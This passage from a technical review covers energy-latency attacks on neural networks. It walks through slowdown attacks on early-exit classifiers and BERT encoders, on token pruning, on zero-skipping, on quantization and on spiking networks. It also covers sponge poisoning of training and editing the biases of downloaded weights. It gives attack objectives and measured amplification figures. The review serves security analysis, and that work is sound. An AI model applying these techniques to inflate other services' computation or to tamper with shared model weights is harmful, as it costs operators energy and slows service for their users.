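The per-sample attack also uses more of the attacker's computation than it wastes of the victim's, because each perturbation takes several forward and backward passes through the model. The universal attack avoids this problem because the attacker computes one perturbation and reuses it indefinitely, but this attack restores much less of the skipped work.

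Early exit can also reduce communication. Hong and colleagues split MSDNet between a small device, which runs the layers up to the first exit, and a cloud server, which receives only the pictures that this exit classifies with low confidence. Sending a picture and getting the answer takes about 11 milliseconds. The device normally sends 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures, so the average network delay is about 0.5 milliseconds. DeepSloth raised the share to 96% and the average delay to about 11 milliseconds, roughly a 20-fold increase. On Tiny ImageNet, where the device already sent 67% of pictures, the delay grew only 1.5-fold. The paper's own figure for this test, an amplification of 1.5 to 5 times, compares the victim's added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each picture.

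Accuracy usually fell along with speed. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it dropped from 88% to 13% under the per-sample attack and to 65% under the universal one. But the slowdown doesn't require wrong answers. When Hong and colleagues changed the attack's target from a uniform prediction to one that slightly favoured the correct class, accuracy was 81% and the network still skipped only about 2% of its work.

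### Early exit in BERT

Chen and colleagues adapted the attack to text with a method called SAME. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) as classifiers with an exit at each layer. Each model used either entropy or patience as its criterion for exiting early.

SAME uses two objectives, one for each test. The first pushes every exit towards a uniform prediction, as in DeepSloth. The second pushes neighbouring exits towards different predictions by giving each exit a target class, which is its top-ranked class unless that matches the previous exit's target, in which case it is the second-ranked class. SAME gives more weight to layers beyond the point where the text currently exits. It then uses gradients to find the most important words, tries about 100 replacements or misspellings, and keeps the five texts that exit latest. It can change up to 10% of the words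 and needs white-box access.

On SST-2, a set of film reviews, BERT with entropy-based exits normally ran 5 of its 12 layers on average. When SAME changed words in the reviews, BERT ran about 11 layers, an amplification factor of 2.2. With a looser stopping threshold, the factor was about 2.6. On CoLA, the grammar task, the same design normally skipped only about a quarter of its layers, so making it run nearly all of them gave a factor of just 1.3. Chen and colleagues report that SAME removed 80% of the speed gain from early exits on average across models and tasks.

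*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) tested three exit designs. DeeBERT decides when to exit using entropy, PABEE using patience, and PastFuture by combining the predictions of earlier exits with estimates of what later exits will predict. The paper's attack, WAFFLE, replaces words with near-synonyms that push the exits towards uniform predictions. For each design, the table shows the task with the largest amplification factor, again calculated from efficacy.

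| Design | Encoder | Task | Work skipped, before and after | Factor | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | BERT | MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 35%, 9% | 1.4 | 82%, 61% |
| PABEE | ALBERT | SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 37%, 8% | 1.5 | 93%, 50% |
| PastFuture | ALBERT | MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 50%, 5% | 1.9 | 86%, 45% |

Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex designs are more vulnerable. This may be partly true, but PastFuture also normally skips more work than the others, so an attack can remove more savings. WAFFLE removed 74%, 78% and 90% of the savings in these three rows, so the designs differ less by this measure than by loss in efficacy.

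The patience setting also limits how much an attack can slow the network. Coalson and colleagues required six consecutive agreements, which takes at least seven exits, so PABEE could never stop before layer 7. An attack could therefore raise the number of layers run from 7 to 12 at most, a factor of about 1.7. Setting the patience higher reduces the savings on ordinary inputs, so an attack has less computation to add back.

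The kind of change WAFFLE made to a text mattered more than the number of words it changed, which had no relation to the slowdown. Of 100 especially effective texts, 84 had a subject and verb that no longer agreed, and 31 had a changed name. In one case, "I'll work on it if I can" became "I'll task on it if me can", and the exit moved from layer 7 to layer 12. Coalson and colleagues suggest that such sentences are unlike BERT's training data, which makes the predictions at its exits less certain. If so, badly written text that isn't an attack might also slow a multi-exit encoder down, though they didn't test this.

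### How token pruning works

A network with token pruning runs all its layers, but on fewer and fewer tokens. Given an image of a dog on a lawn, it might drop most of the grass patches early and keep the patches that show the dog. A layer's operations grow at least in proportion to the number of tokens, so dropping half of the tokens saves at least half of that layer's operations.

Most attacks on image models target three designs:

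- A-ViT gives each token a halting score at every layer and adds the scores up. A token drops out once its total reaches a threshold close to 1. The score comes from a single number in the token's vector.
- AdaViT adds a small decision network to each layer, which chooses the tokens and attention heads to use and can skip parts of the layer altogether.
- ATS ranks tokens by how much attention the classification token, an extra token that collects information for the final answer, pays to them. It then samples from this ranking.

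Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. ATS lays the scores end to end on a line of length 1 and picks the tokens found at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The first three points fall on the first token, and the fourth falls on the third token. ATS keeps each selected token once, so two tokens remain. If all four scores were 0.25, each point would fall on a different token, and ATS would keep all four. An attacker therefore wants the scores to be as equal as possible.

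Text encoders use similar designs. Transkimmer adds a small network to each layer of BERT or RoBERTa that marks each token as "keep" or "skip". Other designs, such as PoWER-BERT, always drop the same share of tokens. The amount of work they save doesn't depend on the content of the text, so an attacker can't change the text to restore the skipped work.

### Attacks on token pruning in images

Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, attacked all three image designs with altered pixels. Their objective has two parts:

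$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

The first part keeps tokens in the network. It pushes the scores towards a uniform distribution for ATS, the halting scores towards zero for A-ViT, and every decision towards "keep" for AdaViT. The second part keeps the class predictions close to those for the original image, so the attack is harder to notice. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts.

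The table shows the results of the per-image attack on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Without pruning, it needs 4.6 GFLOPs per image.

| Design | Normal GFLOPs | GFLOPs under attack | Savings recovered | Factor | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 3.09 | 4.20 | 74% | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 44% | 1.45 | 2.04 |
| A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.60 | 100% | 1.29 | 1.29 |

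A-ViT is the most vulnerable design when measured by the share of savings recovered, and AdaViT is the least. The order is reversed when measured by amplification factor, because AdaViT normally saves the most. Operations for ATS rose by 36%. The introduction to *DeSparsify* gives this increase as 74%, but 74% is actually the share of savings recovered.

Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point in all three cases. The attack also worked better on easy images. With ATS, it raised computation from about 2.7 to 4.2 GFLOPs for easy images, but only from 3.3 to 3.9 for harder ones.

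For two of the designs, these gains exist only on paper. The A-ViT and AdaViT programs replace dropped tokens with zeros but still process them, so an ordinary graphics processor does the same work whether or not the image is an attack. Yehezkel and colleagues calculated the operations that better software could save. ATS really does remove tokens, so they measured its running time and energy on a graphics processor:

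| Image and network | Time per image (ms) | Energy (mJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal image, no pruning | 10.9 | 3,020 |
| Normal image, ATS | 12.8 | 2,663 |
| Attacked image, ATS | 13.8 | 4,595 |

ATS made the network slower even without an attack, because its sampling step took longer than the operations it saved. On normal images it used 12% less energy than the unpruned network, but under attack it used about 50% more. Restoring the skipped operations can't explain that increase, so either the pruning software added work of its own or the measurement is off. A universal perturbation also raised ATS's energy use by 27% but its operations by only 7%. These energy figures need to be independently replicated before anyone uses them to estimate costs.

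In *SlowFormer*, Navaneet and colleagues trained a single 64-by-64-pixel patch and pasted it into the top-left corner of every image. This is more practical than changing individual pixels, because an attacker could in principle put the patch in front of a camera, whereas changing pixels requires access to the image between the camera and the computer. For A-ViT and AdaViT, they reversed the part of the training objective that normally rewards dropping tokens. For ATS, they trained the patch to spread the classification token's attention evenly over the other tokens.

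The patch covers only 16 of the image's 196 tokens, or 8%, according to the supplement to *SlowFormer* (2024). Yet *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) reports that the patch raised A-ViT's computation by 24%, from 3.7 to 4.6 GFLOPs. Most of the increase must therefore come from tokens outside the patch that the network would otherwise have dropped. The patch can affect those tokens because attention mixes information from all the tokens.

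In the survey, the recovered share is 100% for A-ViT, 60% for ATS and 40% for AdaViT. Accuracy fell far more than under the per-image attack, with listed losses of 76% to 78%. Navaneet and colleagues assumed that power use rises with the number of operations rather than measuring it.

### Attacks on token pruning in text

*No-Skim* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attacked BERT and RoBERTa models that use Transkimmer to drop tokens. The attack finds the word that most affects how many tokens the model keeps, tries replacements or extra characters, selects the best candidate, and repeats. On film reviews, changing five words raised the average share of tokens that BERT kept from 46% to 67%. If the work is proportional to the number of tokens kept, that is an amplification factor of 1.47. RoBERTa reached the same factor on the paraphrase task.

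The abstract gives a worst-case increase of 145%, but the largest ratio in the main results is 1.47, an increase of 47%. Zhang and colleagues may have meant that the attacked input takes about 145% of the normal work. The share of surviving tokens also leaves out the extra tokens that can appear when an inserted character splits a word, as in the sponge examples, so the actual work may have risen by more than 47%.

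As a side effect, the attack lowered accuracy on film reviews from 90% to 75% and BERT's accuracy on the paraphrase task from 85% to 39%. It still fell far short of the limit, which is about 2.2 for a network that normally keeps 46% of its tokens.

### Attacks on unfamiliar models

Most of these figures come from white-box attacks. An attacker without access to the model can train a similar one, called a surrogate, craft inputs that slow it down, and hope that they also slow the target.

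Attacks on early-exit image classifiers transfer between models to some extent. DeepSloth images made for MSDNet gave a factor of about 1.6 on VGG-16, compared with 4.3 for images made for VGG-16 itself. Images made for VGG-16 gave a factor of only 1.2 on MSDNet. Using a surrogate trained on half of the victim's data raised the factor to about 2.4. Attacks on pruning transfer less well. Navaneet and colleagues say that their patch works across images but not across models, and Yehezkel and colleagues found that perturbations made for one pruning design had little effect on most others. Training a perturbation against all three designs at once worked much better, with factors of 1.24 to 1.40, but the attacker still has to know the underlying network.

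In Coalson and colleagues' transfer tests, the choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of exit design. When the surrogate and victim both used BERT but had different exit designs, the attack kept a good part of its effect, with factors of about 1.3 and 1.4 on two tasks. When the exit design was the same but the surrogate used BERT and the victim ALBERT, the factors were 1.01 and 1.03. Many services build on the same few public encoders, so an attacker has a fair chance of picking the right one. However, the attacker in these tests also knew the training data for the task, which an outsider often would not.

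An attacker can also use response time. *SlowBERT* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses it to estimate which exit the model took. *No-Skim* does something similar for token pruning, dividing the response time by the number of tokens, which it estimates with a public tokenizer. On BERT and film reviews, *No-Skim*'s method gave a factor of 1.35, not far below the white-box result. However, preparing each text with five changes took 42 to 61 seconds, and network delays could easily hide the small time differences that the search relies on.

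Coalson and colleagues also looked for a single word that slows the model down on any text. The best of 1,000 random words was "unable". Putting it in front of every film review reduced efficacy by 9%, or by 18% when the word was repeated three times. This takes almost no effort, but it adds less work for the victim than it saves the attacker.

### Encoders that return only vectors

None of these attacks targeted an encoder that returns only vectors. The text experiments come closest, because they used pre-trained encoders fine-tuned as classifiers.

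| Source | Network tested as a classifier | Pre-trained encoder underneath | Basis for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Convolutional networks | No | Class probabilities |
| Chen and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | Yes | Class probabilities or agreement |
| Coalson and colleagues | BERT, ALBERT | Yes | Class probabilities or agreement |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa | Yes | A small network at each layer |
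| Yehezkel and colleagues | DeiT and T2T-ViT | Trained on labelled images | Attention, halting scores or decision networks |
| Navaneet and colleagues | Vision transformers | Trained for classification | Attention, halting scores or decision networks |

The distinction matters most for early exit. An encoder such as CLIP's image encoder has no fixed set of classes, and its provider doesn't know what categories each customer will use. It therefore can't use exit rules that require 90% confidence in a class or agreement between two exits on one. DeepSloth, SAME and WAFFLE need class predictions at the exits, so they don't apply directly to such an encoder. A customer who downloads it and adds class-based exits would introduce the vulnerability themselves.

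An encoder could use a stopping test that doesn't involve classes, such as stopping when a layer barely changes the vector. An attacker would then look for an input whose vector keeps changing from layer to layer. That attack seems feasible, but the class-based results don't show how well it would work. The nearest evidence is a test by Hong and colleagues on SkipNet, an image classifier that skips blocks without using an internal classifier. DeepSloth images made for MSDNet reduced SkipNet's computational savings from about 50% to 32%, which increased its computation by a factor of roughly 1.4, even though the attack was designed for a different mechanism.

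Attacks on token pruning transfer more easily to encoders. ATS, A-ViT, AdaViT and Transkimmer use attention or internal values to choose which tokens to keep, not class predictions. The part of DeSparsify that keeps tokens in the network would therefore work unchanged on a vector-only encoder with one of these designs. Only the part that preserves the predicted class would need a replacement, such as a penalty for changing the output vector. This makes encoders with token pruning the more likely target, though the effect on such an encoder still has to be measured.

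The same reasoning applies to newer designs. Token merging combines similar tokens instead of dropping them. If it merges a fixed number per layer, every image takes the same amount of work and an attacker can't increase it. If it merges only tokens whose similarity exceeds a threshold, an attacker could try to prevent merging by making the tokens less alike. A mixture-of-experts encoder sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. If every token uses the same number of experts, the operation count stays fixed, but an input that sends most tokens to one expert could still cause a delay while that expert's processor works through them. The limit on restored work wouldn't cover that delay, which depends on how the service spreads the experts across its machines.

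## Can an input cancel savings from zeros and low precision?

Early exit and token pruning skip whole layers or tokens. Some chips and programs save work on a finer scale, by skipping multiplications by zero or using fewer bits per number. Both kinds of saving can depend on the input, so an attacker can choose inputs that cancel part of them. The effect is usually small. In a side-by-side test, attacks on zero-skipping raised energy use by at most about 3%, and the main attack on low precision increased running time by about 9%.

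### Where the zeros come from

Many image networks apply the function ReLU after each layer:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a layer computes −1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 2.1, the next layer receives 0, 0.4, 0 and 2.1. When the next layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, half of the products are zero whatever the weights are. Activation sparsity is the share of these intermediate values that are zero, and activation density is the share that are nonzero.

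A sparsity-aware accelerator is a chip that can use these zeros to save work, by storing only the non-zero values and their positions and skipping multiplications that would give zero. Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020), in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, found that zeros made up 48–74% of the activations in the networks they tested. The share varies between inputs even without an attack. Across 500 ordinary pictures, one small network's running time on the Cnvlutin accelerator varied by nearly 10%.

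A graphics processor running ordinary dense code gains little from zeros in activations. It multiplies large blocks of numbers in lockstep, and the zeros fall in different places for each input. Finding them and regrouping the other values can take longer than multiplying by zero. Müller and Quiring (2024) point out in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* that Nvidia's A100 can skip zero weights if two of every four are zero. But the weights are the same for every input, so an attacker can't change that saving. The attack needs hardware or software that skips zeros in activations, such as some phone chips and a few specialised programs for ordinary processors.

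### Why many encoders have few zeros

BERT and the standard vision transformer use a different function, GELU:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. GELU turns −1 into about −0.16 and −2 into about −0.05. These numbers are small, but a chip can't skip them without changing the result. The output is exactly zero only if the input is zero or so negative that the number format rounds the output to zero. An encoder with GELU therefore offers few savings for an attacker to cancel.

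Coarser rounding could bring the zeros back. GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, so a format with steps of 0.4 between neighbouring numbers would round every negative output to zero. A chip that combined such a format with zero skipping might be vulnerable even with GELU, though none of the experiments below tested such a chip.

ReLU is still common in convolutional encoders, including the ResNets that SimCLR and some versions of CLIP use. The attacks below are most relevant to those encoders when they run on hardware that skips zeros.

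### Removing the zeros

Krithivasan and colleagues alter a picture so that the network produces fewer zeros but still predicts the same class. Their attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}(x) + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(x)$$

The first term measures the share of zeros with a smooth approximation, because a plain count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The second term penalises any move away from the class that the network gave the original picture, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. For a given $c$, the attack changes the picture in small steps along the gradient and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. If the class has changed by the end, the attack raises $c$ and starts again from the original picture. Otherwise it lowers $c$ to remove more zeros.

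The first term doesn't involve classes, so an attacker could adapt this method to a vector-only encoder in the same way as the attacks on token pruning.

In tests on four networks, Krithivasan and colleagues reduced activation sparsity by a factor of 1.16 to 1.82 without lowering accuracy. Running time on an accelerator rose by a factor of 1.12 to 1.59, and the energy-delay product, which is energy multiplied by running time, rose by a factor of 1.18 to 1.99. This product counts the slowdown both directly and through the energy, so it overstates the effect on an electricity bill. If the low ends of the running-time and energy-delay ranges come from the same network, and the high ends do too, energy alone rose by about 5–25%.

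The slowdown closely follows the number of non-zero values. The classifier VGG-16 normally has 45–50% zeros, and the attack cut that share by a factor of 1.79. If the share of zeros starts at 47.5%, the share of non-zero values rises from 52.5% to about 73.5%, a factor of 1.4. The accelerator also took nearly 1.4 times as long, processing 21 frames in the time it normally needs for 30.

### Why flat images work

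An attacker may not need gradients. Müller and Quiring noticed that the images that produced the fewest zero activations, whether natural or crafted, had large areas of a single colour. They traced the effect to three consecutive steps in many convolutional networks.

First, a convolution compares each small area of the picture with a pattern, such as an edge. A flat area matches no pattern well, so its responses are close to zero, while a textured picture gives a wide range of positive and negative responses. Next, batch normalisation rescales and shifts the responses, using values that stay fixed after training. Finally, ReLU sets negative responses to zero.

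The shift decides which responses survive. For each channel (the responses to one pattern), there is a threshold

$$\theta = \mu - \frac{\beta\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance recorded during training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When $\gamma$ is positive, responses above $\theta$ pass through ReLU and the others become zero. Müller and Quiring found that $\theta$ is more often negative than positive in common networks.

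Suppose $\theta$ is −0.1. If a flat picture gives responses between −0.05 and 0.05, all of them pass. If a textured picture gives responses spread evenly between −2 and 2, nearly half of them become zero.

Müller and Quiring built two simple attacks that use this effect. One measures the density that many natural pictures produce and picks the picture with the highest. The other generates nearly flat pictures by drawing each pixel from a very narrow normal distribution, which varies them just enough that the attacker doesn't send the same picture every time. On ResNet-18, the flat pictures raised the density after ReLU from 0.592 to 0.710. Across seven networks the rise was 10–20%, similar to that from the original sponge examples. Finding a sponge example by genetic search took 25 to 106 minutes per picture, while generating a flat picture took almost no time. The pictures also worked on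 networks other than the one used to select or tune them.

These measurements are of density, not energy or time. The explanation also depends on batch normalisation and ReLU, which standard vision transformers don't use, so there is no reason to expect flat pictures to slow them the same way.

### How much energy the attacks add

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues ran several of these attacks on the same two classifiers and estimated the energy each picture would take on an accelerator that skips zeros. The table gives average energy in millijoules. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack by Krithivasan and colleagues, labeled "sparsity attack" here.

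| Classifier | Pictures | Normal | Flat pictures | Sparsity attack | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 50.57 | 51.66 | 50.68 | 94%, 80% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 50.86 | 52.43 | 50.91 | 73%, 71% |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 82.23 | 81.12 | 82.88 | 94%, 21% |
| MobileNet-V2 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.34 | 82.79 | 82.52 | 73%, 69% |

In the first row, flat pictures raise the energy by 1.09 millijoules, or about 2%. A million of them would take about 0.3 watt-hours more than a million ordinary pictures. In the third row, flat pictures lower the energy, so the threshold effect doesn't hold for every trained network. Sponge examples made with gradients also use less energy than ordinary pictures in three of the four cases. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to a search method that is sensitive to its starting point.

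The accelerator's modest savings explain much of this. When it runs ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, it uses 86.6% of the energy it would need without zero skipping, so the amplification factor can't exceed 1.15. The flat pictures cancelled about 14% of the savings.

The sparsity attack was much less effective in the survey's test than in the original paper, where it slowed an accelerator by at least 12% without reducing accuracy. The two tests used different networks and estimated resource use differently. The survey also lists no public code for the attack, so the version it tested may be weaker than the original. Neither result was measured on an encoder in service, and a chip that saves more from zeros than the survey's could lose more to the attack.

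### Dynamic quantization

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit floating-point numbers. This saves memory and can speed up multiplication. But an 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so representing a large number can leave too little precision for small ones. If the largest value in a row is 60 and the rest are below 1, neighbouring 8-bit values are about 0.5 apart, and rounding loses most of the information in the small values.

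LLM.int8(), a method available through the Hugging Face software library, handles this by treating large values separately. A layer's input is a table with one row per token and one column per feature. The program multiplies it by the weights in three steps:

1. It looks for columns that contain at least one outlier, a value with magnitude above a threshold, usually 6.
2. It multiplies those columns in 16-bit precision and the others in 8-bit precision.
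3. It converts the 8-bit results back to 16 bits and adds the two parts.

This is called dynamic quantization because the split depends on the input. The number of multiplications stays the same, but with more outliers, more of them use 16-bit numbers, which take more resources to multiply. A single large value moves a whole column to 16 bits, even if the other tokens have small values in that column.

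*QuantAttack* (Baras, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) exploits this rule. The attack pushes the four largest values in each column towards 70 if they are below the threshold. A second loss term keeps the class scores close to those for the original image. The attack can be adapted to vector-only encoders in the same way.

The table shows amplification factors for two vision transformers, ViT and DeiT, on an ordinary graphics processor. The universal perturbations could change each pixel by up to twice as much as the per-image ones.

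| Network | Attack | Outliers | Memory | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Per image | 16.8 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| ViT | Universal | 3.1 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| ViT | Sponge example | 1.2 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| DeiT | Per image | 5.3 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| DeiT | Universal | 2.3 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| DeiT | Sponge example | 1.6 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

The attack increases the number of outliers 17-fold, but ViT has very few to begin with. Its quantized layers have about 83,000 input columns in total. If each outlier in the paper's count is one column, the attack raises the share processed in 16 bits from about 0.3% to 5%, and the rest stay in 8 bits. The new outliers appear only in the last three of the 12 layers, because normalisation in the earlier layers scales the values down before they can cross the threshold.

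The energy ratios are more useful than the absolute figures. Baras and colleagues list about 300 joules and a running time of 20 milliseconds for ViT. That would require 15 kilowatts, far more than one graphics card draws, so the energy figure probably covers many runs.

Sponge examples had almost no effect on time or energy. This is weak evidence for the argument about GELU, because the graphics processor wouldn't have skipped the zeros anyway.

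Attacks that change the image more use more of the victim's resources. When Baras and colleagues allowed perturbations large enough to make the image look like pure noise, memory use rose by 70%, time by 25% and energy by 12%. Perturbations made for ViT had little effect on DeiT, and vice versa, but a single perturbation trained on both models increased the running time of each by at least 7%.

An attacked image can also reduce the savings on other users' images in the same batch. LLM.int8() stacks all the images in a batch into one table, so an outlier from one image moves the whole column to 16 bits for every image. One attacked image raised memory use by 11.7% in a batch of two, but only 3.5% in a batch of 16. Larger batches contain more natural outliers, so the attacker's outliers often land in columns that would have used 16 bits anyway.

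Static quantization avoids the extra work by fixing the precision in advance, but outliers can still lower the encoder's accuracy. Without the term that preserves the class, the same attack cut the accuracy of two statically quantized versions of ViT and DeiT to about 10%, compared with 20–26% under LLM.int8().

### Spiking networks

In a spiking network, nearly all of the computation depends on the input, because the number of operations grows with the number of pulses. Each unit adds up incoming pulses, and the total gradually leaks away. If the total crosses a threshold, the unit sends a pulse to every unit it connects to. On a chip designed for such networks, a unit that sends no pulses uses almost no energy.

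Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three spiking classifiers by pushing every unit to fire at every time step. They estimated the energy by counting operations and assigning 23.6 picojoules to each, the published figure for Intel's Loihi 1 chip. This estimate leaves out the chip's constant power draw, and including it would make the amplification factors smaller.

| Task | Normal energy | Per-sample attack | Universal attack |
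|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.40 mJ | 5.06 mJ | 4.04 mJ |
| Spoken digits | 0.059 mJ | 0.093 mJ | 0.073 mJ |
| Hand gestures | 8.98 mJ | 22.22 mJ | 9.79 mJ |

On hand-gesture samples, the per-sample attack changed only about 0.1% of the input positions, and the predicted class stayed the same for 98% of them. But finding each altered input took about four minutes on an A100, which is far too slow for a live sensor.

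The universal attack adds one fixed pattern to every input and takes about a minute to prepare. An attacker could deliver it through a compromised sensor driver, or perhaps with a fixed light in front of the camera. The attack lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, which makes it easier to notice. On a gesture sensor that runs once a second, the attack would use about 70 extra joules a day, or 7 watt-hours a year.

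## Can poisoning leave the finished encoder costlier to run?

An attacker who tampers with training can make a network use more energy or time on ordinary inputs, so nobody has to send it specially crafted ones. In tests on image classifiers, this raised energy use on a simulated chip by up to 57%. But the published attacks require control over the training program or access to the finished weights, and someone who only uploads data to the web has neither.

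### Access to data, training and weights

An attacker with access only to data puts pictures or text where the developer will collect them. The developer then trains on this material with the usual program and loss.

An attacker who controls the training code can change the loss itself. A contractor has this access, and a participant in federated learning has part of it. In federated learning, many parties compute weight updates on their own data and a server combines them.

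Anyone can download a public encoder, edit some of its weights and upload the result as a copy, without having any role in training. For public encoders, this is probably the easiest route after adding data, since the attacker only has to persuade people to download the altered copy.

### Sponge poisoning

In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to produce very few zeros, so a chip that skips multiplications by zero can skip very few of them. In their attack scenario, the victim sends a dataset and a model description to a contractor, then checks the returned model's accuracy.

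The contractor chooses a share of the training samples, $P$, from the full set $D$ and looks for weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathcal{L}(x,y,w)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in P}E(x,w)$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss. $E$ estimates how many activations are non-zero when the network processes $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this estimate matters compared with accuracy. The minus sign makes training favour weights that produce more non-zero activations.

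$E$ is a smooth approximation of the count, with one term for each activation $\phi$:

$$\frac{\phi^2}{\phi^2+\sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.0001$, an activation of 0 contributes 0, one of 0.01 contributes 0.5, and one of 0.1 contributes 0.99. Increasing an activation beyond 0.1 adds almost nothing, so the network can keep its activations small. This avoids a conflict with weight decay, a common part of training that penalises large weights.

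Cinà and colleagues also tried the measure from the original sponge examples, which rewards large activations. It raised energy use by less than 1% at best and cut VGG-16's accuracy on pictures of faces from 77% to between 19% and 27%.

Training uses the usual loss for samples outside $P$ and adds the extra term for samples inside it. This form of poisoning changes the loss but leaves the pictures and labels in $P$ unchanged, so an outsider who can only upload pictures can't carry it out. Cinà and colleagues leave attackers who control only some of the training data to future work.

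They tested two networks on small everyday pictures (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and celebrity faces (CelebA). The table shows the stronger version of the attack with 15% of samples in $P$. The energy ratio is the simulated energy with zero skipping divided by the energy without it, so 100% means that zero skipping saves no energy. "Repaired" refers to an attempt to undo the attack.

| Pictures | Network | Energy ratio: clean, poisoned, repaired | Amplification factor | Accuracy: clean, poisoned, repaired |
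|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 75%, 92%, 77% | 1.23 | 92%, 91%, 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 69%, 89%, 71% | 1.30 | 88%, 88%, 86% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 77%, 97%, 86% | 1.26 | 95%, 93%, 93% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 71%, 96%, 91% | 1.35 | 93%, 93%, 90% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 67%, 98%, 56% | 1.46 | 76%, 78%, 78% |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 63%, 98%, 56% | 1.57 | 77%, 80%, 79% |

The attack cancels most of the savings, and the factor is largest where the clean network saves the most. For VGG-16 on CelebA, the attack nearly reaches the limit of 1.59, the factor that would result from removing every zero. Most of the new activity comes from ReLU and from max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. In some layers, every ReLU output became non-zero.

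Reducing $P$ from 15% to 5% of the samples barely changed the results, probably because every input passes through the same weights, so a federated participant who contributes only a few updates could still do much of the damage. The strength $\lambda$ mattered more. With $\lambda = 1$, the factors ranged from 1.12 to 1.54.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they ran sponge poisoning for their survey. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the energy ratio rose only from 86.6% to 87.1%, a factor of about 1.006, and accuracy barely changed. The survey's clean network already had fewer zeros, and a weaker attack setting might explain the rest of the difference. The factors in the table therefore show what the attack can do after tuning, and an attacker who tunes it poorly may achieve almost nothing.

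### Repairing a poisoned classifier

Cinà and colleagues repaired their classifiers by training them further with the sign of the extra term reversed, so that the loss penalised non-zero activations. On CelebA, the repaired networks had lower energy ratios than the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, repair removed about 88% of the increase, but for VGG-16 on traffic signs it removed only about 18%, and accuracy fell by three points.

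Fully repairing the networks also took about as much computation as training a new model. After only a few epochs of repair, they still used more energy or were less accurate than clean ones. Cinà and colleagues therefore recommend throwing the poisoned model away. The customer in their scenario outsourced the training because it was too expensive, and so can't afford the repair either.

### Tests on phones

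Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the attack on real hardware in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023). They trained two small classifiers, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, with 25% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures in $P$. An Android app then classified test pictures repeatedly, with the phone in flight mode and the screen dimmed.

On a phone with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip, the clean MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery, while versions poisoned with $\lambda$ at 1, 10 and 20 used 17%, 20% and 21%. Poisoning raised MobileNetV2's use from 16% to 20%. On the older Snapdragon 845, battery use rose by two or three points, but other readings were not clearly consistent with this, and Wang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. They suggest that newer chips are more vulnerable because their accelerators are better.

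The app's own readings of current and voltage cast doubt on the larger increases. Once the phone had warmed up, the most strongly poisoned MobileNetV3 drew 12% more power than the clean one but finished 9% sooner. Multiplying power by time gives about 14.4 kilojoules for the poisoned network and 14.1 for the clean one, an increase of 2%. By the same calculation, the version with $\lambda$ at 10 used 4% less energy than the clean network, and poisoned MobileNetV2 used 1% less.

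A network that skips fewer operations shouldn't finish sooner, so something else probably affected the runs. Phones slow their processors when they get hot, and the battery figures are whole percentages. The results are consistent with a small rise in energy use but don't establish one, and they show no clear slowdown.

### Editing the biases of a trained network

SkipSponge, a 2024 attack by Lintelo and colleagues, changes a trained model's biases directly, without a poisoned training run. A bias is a fixed number that a layer usually adds to each value before ReLU. If the attacker raises the bias by 0.5, a value of −0.3 becomes 0.2, so ReLU no longer sets it to zero and the next layer has to process it.

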